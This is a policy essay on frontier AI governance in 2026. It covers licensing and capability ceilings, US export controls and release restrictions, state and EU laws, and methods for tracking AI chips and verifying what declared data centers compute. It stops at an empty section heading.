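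People often use "license" to describe weaker rules. Registration requires a developer to tell the government that it exists, reporting requires it to disclose what it has done, and in an audit an outsider checks whether it follows its rules. In each case, the developer can keep working during the review.

Under a licensing requirement, a developer has to wait if the regulator does nothing. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would make testing before release mandatory. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the testers could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if the testers missed their deadline. The framework would therefore require an inspection rather than a license. Anthropic published a proposal eight days later that is closer to licensing, since the government could block or reverse the deployment of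 a model that failed its tests.

### A three-tier design

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a national regulator that would issue three kinds of license. Anyone planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP would need a training license. Applicants would submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down the system if the danger became unacceptable.

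Cloud companies and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 100 H100s, would need a compute license. License holders would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. A developer building on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the changes made the model significantly more capable.

Much of the enforcement would probably come through the compute license. A developer that doesn't apply for a license still needs somewhere to train, and a data center that rents it chips risks losing its own license. The application license covers post-training, which can add a lot of capability after the regulator has approved a model. But someone must still judge whether an upgrade is significant, and the developer has a strong incentive to say it isn't.

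The regulator would supervise models during and after development, and its board could order a shutdown. If a developer broke one of the scheme's outright prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw the developer's licenses, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The threat of losing a license is serious for a company that depends on AI sales. Deletion is less dependable because it works only if the regulator can find every copy.

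### Runs that no regulator may approve

An ordinary licensing scheme works as a safety standard, since the regulator approves a training run $x$ if the risk $\rho(x)$ is acceptably low. To act as a ceiling, it needs a second condition:

$$\rho(x) \le \rho_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad A(x) \le L$$

Here $A(x)$ is the most the resulting model could do and $L$ is the capability ceiling. The regulator has no power to approve a training run expected to produce a model above $L$. Raising $L$ would take a new law or agreement.

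ControlAI's scheme forbids AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, even if they stay under the compute thresholds. It also forbids systems without a safety case (a reasoned argument that the system won't use its dangerous abilities), systems that can escape their designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Read literally, the last prohibition would immediately outlaw much of what the leading companies now do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes frontier developers as already trying hard to automate large parts of their research.

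The harder problem is that nobody knows $A(x)$ when the developer applies. The regulator could address this by licensing a run in stages and letting it continue only after a test at each checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules can depend on dangerous properties directly, because such properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and because a developer has a reason not to look for them if finding them brings regulation. A licensing scheme can avoid the second problem by requiring independent tests for a license.

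They would rather regulate companies than models, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. They do not argue for licenses, but a regulator could license companies on the same basis. It could then set conditions on things that a model license doesn't cover, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets and vets its staff. Cheating would also carry a heavier penalty, because a company that lost its license would have to stop all its frontier work rather than withdraw one model. But a small company with an unusually efficient training method would escape regulation if it spent less than the threshold.

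*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, resembles a licensing scheme, but its risk standard would work against a capability ceiling. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. More capable models promise larger benefits, so this standard would tolerate more risk from them.

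### The United States in 2026

During the summer of 2026, the US government controlled the release of frontier models while denying that it licensed them. The denial is in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The denial covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not affect any powers that agencies hold under other laws.

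Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

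The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. According to the company, the technique had turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was transparent and set out in statute.

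The legal basis was new and rather shaky. The Commerce Department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also held, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

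On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration was to approve the first customers case by case. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.

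Both restrictions were brief. Commerce withdrew the export controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A week later, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval for a full launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

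The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. That seems right for releases. The June 12 letter was legally a license requirement, and OpenAI, after seeing what happened to Anthropic, waited for approval even though no approval process officially existed.

None of this limited what the companies could build. No company needed permission to train a model, and within months OpenAI had the much more capable GPT-6 Astra. A license required only at release comes too late to act as a ceiling, because the model has already been trained.

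The unpublished framework that the administration completed in August moves even further from controlling training. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of its contents. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so testers don't have to evaluate unfinished ones.

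On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on that occasion. The accord set no dates at first. Stan reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors, form safety-monitoring teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

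The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even a strict auditor could check only whether a company meets its own standards, so a company whose standards allow superhuman AI could build it and pass the audit.

### State laws, the EU and Congress

US states and the European Union have binding laws on frontier AI, but none caps model capability or requires developers to get permission before training. The details of the state laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

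| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
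| EU AI Act | Fines on model developers possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, obey orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The state laws combine registration, reporting and audit. In New York, a developer that publishes a poor safety framework might embarrass itself, and one that breaks the law risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company spending billions of dollars on training. The EU's law has more force than the American ones because the EU can order a model off its market, but the developer could keep the model and sell it elsewhere.

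These laws could still help a future licensing regime. They already require developers to identify themselves and describe their safety procedures, and the Illinois law will create demand for qualified auditors. Khan warns Congress against overriding state laws before a federal replacement is working, because many of the measurement methods and assessors that a federal regime would need do not exist yet.

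Several stronger bills are before Congress. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported later that month that negotiations had stalled. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

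Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest toward licensing, since a developer would need approval after training an advanced model and before releasing it.

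The AI Kill Switch Act is at a similarly early stage. The Center for American Progress describes it and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to give the government power to restrict models, with safeguards on the use of that power. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### When a company restrains itself

Without a license requirement, companies decide for themselves whether to delay training or release. In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues in the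 meantime.

The AI Futures Project, in its reply to Amodei, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only about 5 to 7% of a six-week delay. This is not very surprising, because other companies keep training and Anthropic's own experiments keep producing ideas for the next model. The delay may well give Anthropic time to fix particular weaknesses, which was its stated purpose, but it does little to slow the frontier. A license would apply to all the leading US companies at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying.

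### Objections to licensing

Many critics expect the largest companies to end up controlling the regulator. These companies know more about frontier models than any government does, and they can offer to help write the tests. Khan notes that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Secrecy makes this problem worse. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and signed by both the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, warned that a framework shared only with the biggest companies could enable regulatory capture.

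Publishing the rules would help, as would following ordinary US administrative law, which requires an agency to invite public comment and give reasons when it changes a binding rule. Khan also suggests that government staff could run the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier companies. This is sensible but would take far more money than the Commerce Department's testing center now gets. A licensing agency with the center's current budget would either delay every release or approve whatever the companies sent it.

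Licensing could also favor the companies that already lead. They have the money for lawyers and can wait out months of delay. Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it tries to reach the frontier. A high threshold would largely solve this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt nearly every startup, and they count only five to ten US companies at the frontier. A ceiling might weaken the leaders' position over time, because they would have to stop there while other companies caught up.

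I am more worried by the objection that the executive could abuse its power. The Center for American Progress says that under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a favored competitor's. It also notes that before imposing the export controls, the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department. The group accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

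A fixed ceiling leaves less room for this kind of abuse than ordinary licensing does, at least for models above the ceiling, because officials can't license those models and so have no permission to sell or trade. They would still have to decide which models exceed the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues raise the related concern that rules based on an assessor's judgment of risk are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. Courts should therefore be able to review how an agency classified a model, but not to license one that exceeds the ceiling.

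Finally, companies might move abroad. That is harder for a frontier developer than for most software firms, because it would need another country with enough chips, power and data-center space. A government could also require an export license to move the weights, on firmer legal authority than Commerce had in June. American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, so US conditions on them could apply to some data centers overseas. None of this would stop a new company from starting in a country that doesn't require licenses, if it could get the chips.

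### Who a license can bind

Lifland and colleagues think that the US government could, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down today. They think this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, but they might still go past the ceiling. The June export controls could keep Chinese users from accessing Mythos but could not prevent a Chinese company from training an equivalent.

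A license is also a poor restraint on the government that issues it. The executive order that set up voluntary reviews makes it US policy to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". If a president told an intelligence agency to train a system above the ceiling, a regulator in the Commerce Department would probably not hear of it, let alone refuse permission. Legislation could extend the ban to public agencies, but enforcing it would depend on courts and legislators finding out about secret programs. Foreign governments would have even less reason to trust the ban and would want evidence they could check themselves.

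## Tracking AI chips

AI chips are probably the best evidence that one government can offer another, because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make them. Chip tracking means keeping account of every advanced AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The number of missing chips, $M$, is

$$M = S_0 + P - R - F$$

where $S_0$ is the stock when an agreement begins, $P$ is production since then, $R$ is the number retired, and $F$ is the number that inspectors find in declared facilities. If $M$ is zero and the other figures are right, the accounts are complete.

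The other figures may well be wrong. If inspectors underestimate the opening stock by 100,000 chips, the accounts can balance even with that many chips in an undeclared building. An owner could also report working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would want to watch the chips being destroyed.

### From lithography machine to data center

The AI chip supply chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make logic dies, which do a chip's arithmetic, from designs by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI. The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists SK Hynix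 and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States as the three main HBM producers.

TSMC then joins dies and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Manufacturers such as Super Micro build the packaged chips into servers, which go to data centers, often through distributors and resellers.

Advanced packaging plants look like the best place to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. An inspector at a logic plant would have to pick out AI dies from a much larger number made for phones and other products, while nearly everything at an advanced packaging plant is an AI chip. Packaging also happens about eight weeks before shipment, which gives inspectors time to ask where a batch is going.

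Chips get harder to count after that. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

### Registries and location checks

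A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and intended location, and the registry's operator updates the entry at every sale. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry but only three include inspections of chip plants. This is strange, because without inspections the count of chips produced depends on what manufacturers report. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. These notices would give the US much of the information it needs for a registry of chips abroad.

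A registry shows where a chip ought to be, and a location check tests whether it is there. CSET compared five types of check and found only two good enough: physical inspection and a method based on the timing of signals. In the timing method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round trip, $t$. If $v$ is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance $d$ from the server must satisfy

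$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km of it. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. A quick reply to a server in Singapore is therefore good evidence that the chip isn't in China, while a slow reply shows very little about where the chip is.

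Location verification is fairly cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded in 2024 that it could run purely in software, which would help with some chips already in use. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location verification did. Even so, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It predicts that the checks will mainly generate leads for inspectors and raise smugglers' costs. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several sales. Without such a record, nobody would notice if a chip stopped responding to location checks.

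A more basic problem is that these checks were designed for export controls, which depend on whether a chip is in a forbidden country, while a capability ceiling depends on whether it is in a declared building. A signal that locates a chip to within a few hundred kilometers would show that it had crossed a border, but a government could easily move it undetected from a declared data center to a secret one nearby. Inspectors would therefore still have to visit declared data centers and count the chips.

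US legislation has the same limitation. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The mechanism could be timed signals, inspections or company attestations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Companies such as GeoComply already promote timing-based checks, though GeoComply, as a vendor, has an obvious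 interest in the bill.

Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that the March text requires only "periodic" audits. Random audits would be much better, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The bill also covers only chips abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the bill would leave out most of the world's stock.

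### What export controls add

Export controls keep chips out of places where nobody can inspect them. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 it began to allow some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

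So far China's own government has held back much of the trade. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

Controls on chip shipments also don't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping this trade after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Even a perfect registry would only show that these chips were in their permitted locations in Malaysia or Singapore, not that a Chinese developer was training on them. Detecting that training requires checks on what the chips are doing.

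### The state of the accounts

No government has published a full count of the world's AI chips. The best public attempt is Epoch AI's, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to see how much of the stock outsiders can trace:

| Part of the stock | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips counted | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, company not given | 1.12 | 6% |
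| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Housed in identified large sites (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treats one million H100-equivalents as about 5% of its total, which is consistent with a stock of 20 million.

The 15% figure makes chips look harder to track than they are, because Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites. A government could ask Microsoft or Google for the addresses of their other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

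The totals are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI mostly infers them from companies' revenue and estimated chip prices, since nobody outside the industry can count the chips directly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the group discovered it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Such an error is forgivable in a research project, but under a treaty it could start a diplomatic crisis over nonexistent chips.

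### Why the number matters more than the share

A million missing chips would be 5% of the stock in the table. Epoch AI also reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the same million chips would be only 2% of it. But they could still reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed compute caps, in about a month if they ran together at 40% of their peak speed.

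The required accuracy therefore depends on the cap. About 80,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, so to rule that out, inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of a stock of 20.2 million. Under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, 80 chips would be enough, so inspectors could miss only about four chips in a million, and no inventory of this size is likely to be that accurate.

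These figures assume that one violator controls all the missing chips and has the power and networking to run them as one system. A million chips scattered among hundreds of small businesses would be a much smaller problem. But inspectors who don't know where the chips are can't assume that they are scattered.

New chips are far easier to control than those already in use. Inspectors could record each new chip at the packaging plant and track it to a declared facility, so they would notice if one failed to arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production if tracking failed. Chips already in use were sold over several years without such records. Someone would have to find them in a one-time search when the agreement begins, and any that the search misses can stay hidden until they wear out.

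Starting to track chips early would therefore help even if no treaty followed for years. Each year of untracked production adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to account for. At recent growth rates, a one-year delay would more than double that stock.

### What smuggling shows

US export controls are the closest thing so far to a trial of chip tracking, and many chips have been smuggled past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, although most of the allegations remain unproven. The rest of the estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption that investigators have detected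 between 10% and 80% of the smuggling.

Two independent checks support an estimate of this general size. Epoch AI made one calculation from chips that went missing outside China and another from sales on China's gray market, and got median estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Treaty inspectors could make the same comparison, since hiding a shipment from it requires consistent records in both countries.

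Prosecutors have begun to act against the larger smuggling schemes. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro over an alleged plan to divert $2.5 billion of servers, and a second case that month involved $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to audit even one customer. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had identified "substantially" all of them, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, more than a third of the chips were hard to find but not missing. A treaty's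 inspectors would need to determine within weeks whether chips were missing, with evidence that a rival government would accept.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. A registry that depends on the seller to report missing chips has a weakness, because the seller may lose business by looking for them.

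A treaty would not necessarily leak as badly as US export controls. The US has been trying to track chips with a small agency and no cooperation from China, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips and make hiding them a crime. However, smuggled chips would be the easiest for a Chinese government to leave out of its declaration, because American sales records place them in other countries. Export controls thus limit how much compute China has, but they also push part of the trade into smuggling, whereas open sales leave records that inspectors could use later.

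### Will the supply chain stay narrow?

All of this assumes that only a few companies can make AI chips, and China has a strong reason to change that. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, not counting smuggled ones.

The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips, but its output is still small compared with America's. The Hudson Institute cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters but admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand,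 according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Memory seems to be a large part of the problem of tracking AI chips. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, so outsiders can't use its suppliers' sales to check how many chips it makes. Stockpiles make tracking even harder. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers outside the four big American designers. Epoch AI links this to reports of Chinese companies buying ahead of new US controls.

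One or two percent of American production is a lot under a ceiling, though it might be negligible in a race. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so even the low estimate for Huawei comes to over 120,000 H100-equivalents a year on paper. A secret program that received all of one year's output could reach 10^27 FLOP within about eight months. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips at Chinese plants as carefully as at TSMC's.

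China would want the same access in return, and TSMC's most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims. Some arrangement with neutral inspectors might get around this, but the political problem looks harder than the technical one. Nearly all of the narrow supply chain lies in the United States or in places friendly to it, which is convenient for Washington but means Beijing might not trust a count made there.

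A secret chip plant is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build one capable of making frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. This will become more feasible if dangerous training runs need fewer or simpler chips. Even then, they expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first, because a plant would be larger and easier to find than the data centers using its chips.

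## Checking what declared data centers are doing

Once inspectors know which chips are in a building, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers, and they look the same either way. Inspectors could tell the difference by examining the owner's code, data and model weights, but few companies or armies would show those to a rival.

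Baker and colleagues split the job into two checks on known data centers: that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that it accounts for all of the chips' time. (Finding buildings that nobody declared is a separate problem.) Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the second check compute accounting. Inspectors want to show that

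$$N \times T - V < H$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $T$ is the hours in the period, $V$ is the chip-hours that inspectors have confirmed as permitted work, and $H$ is the chip-hours that a violation would take.

A data center with 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed needs about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for 99% of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs a thousand times as many, so a much rougher accounting would be enough. But Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, because owners can pool chip-hours from several sites.

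### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Governments could already send inspectors to data centers to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would keep the inventory accurate but show almost nothing about what the chips compute.

People who work in a data center know more about what it is doing. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs simple and nearly ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

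The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic about technology, and lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify today or soon. That may be true of an honest operator, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheater could evade the technical methods until there is much more research.

### Logs and re-running

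The most thorough method is to make the operator keep records and then repeat some of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose the recording step, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a full system:

1. Network taps, devices attached to the data center's cables, compute a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data.
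2. The inspector receives the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks records at random. The operator must produce the matching data.
4. A secure computer with no outside connection repeats the work, checks that the declared model gives the recorded output, and releases only a result in an agreed format.

Random sampling lets inspectors detect false records without checking every record. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and inspectors check $n$ of them, the chance of missing every false one is $(1-f)^n$. With 1% of records false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data center is. But sampling can't reveal work that left no record, so inspectors still need compute accounting.

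Researchers call a similar check for training "proof of learning." The developer saves checkpoints during the run and records the data used between them. An inspector re-runs a few stretches and checks whether each ends at the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to spot code and data designed to fool the re-run.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking for permitted models is easier and is enough for a pause on training, but a capability ceiling allows some training, so it needs both checks. Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into verifying inference.

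Cryptography might eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. But the proof does not cover what the provider's other chips are doing.

So far the hardware exists only on a small scale. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about taps for the much faster links between chips, including whether factories can make enough of them in time.

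### A power meter on the building

During training, thousands of chips compute together at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Power use during inference is much less regular because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle in a building whose owner had declared only inference.

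They simulated the power use of a data center in two versions. A large training run took 90% of peak power in one, and inference took the same share in the other. Both had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. The detector cuts the meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency. A real run's rhythm drifts, so the detector looks for a strong frequency that moves slowly from one frame to the next, a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Its score is

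$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_n}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{n}\left|k_j - k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency band chosen in frame $j$, and $L_j(k_j)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far that band stands out. The second sum penalizes jumps. A score above a set threshold counts as a detection.

When the operator didn't try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Two readings a second were enough. Of the eight ways of hiding a run that were tested, only one seriously weakened the detector, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows.

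Real runs last for weeks, so an inspector can combine many windows. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with the strongest evasion and set the detector's threshold to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. The detector flagged 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have helped much, because 25 of the 200 runs left too little evidence for this test ever to flag them.

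When the team trained a small language model on a real chip, the evasive version also needed 93% more compute to reach the same prediction error, or 81% more after careful tuning. At 93%, a ten-month run would take about nineteen months on the same chips, which gives inspectors more time. But if better algorithms cut training compute by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal assumes, about seven months of progress would offset the 93% increase.

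The power traces were modeled because measurements from real data centers are proprietary. The language model had only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether evasion would be as great a burden at the frontier. The meter also responds to any regular cycle in power use, including those of some ordinary inference jobs and of the small training runs that a ceiling would allow. Power meters therefore suit buildings whose owners promise not to train at all.

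In a follow-up on real hardware, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU and fitted a model to the permitted work only. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that if the operator trains during the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

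### Slower cables and guarded chips

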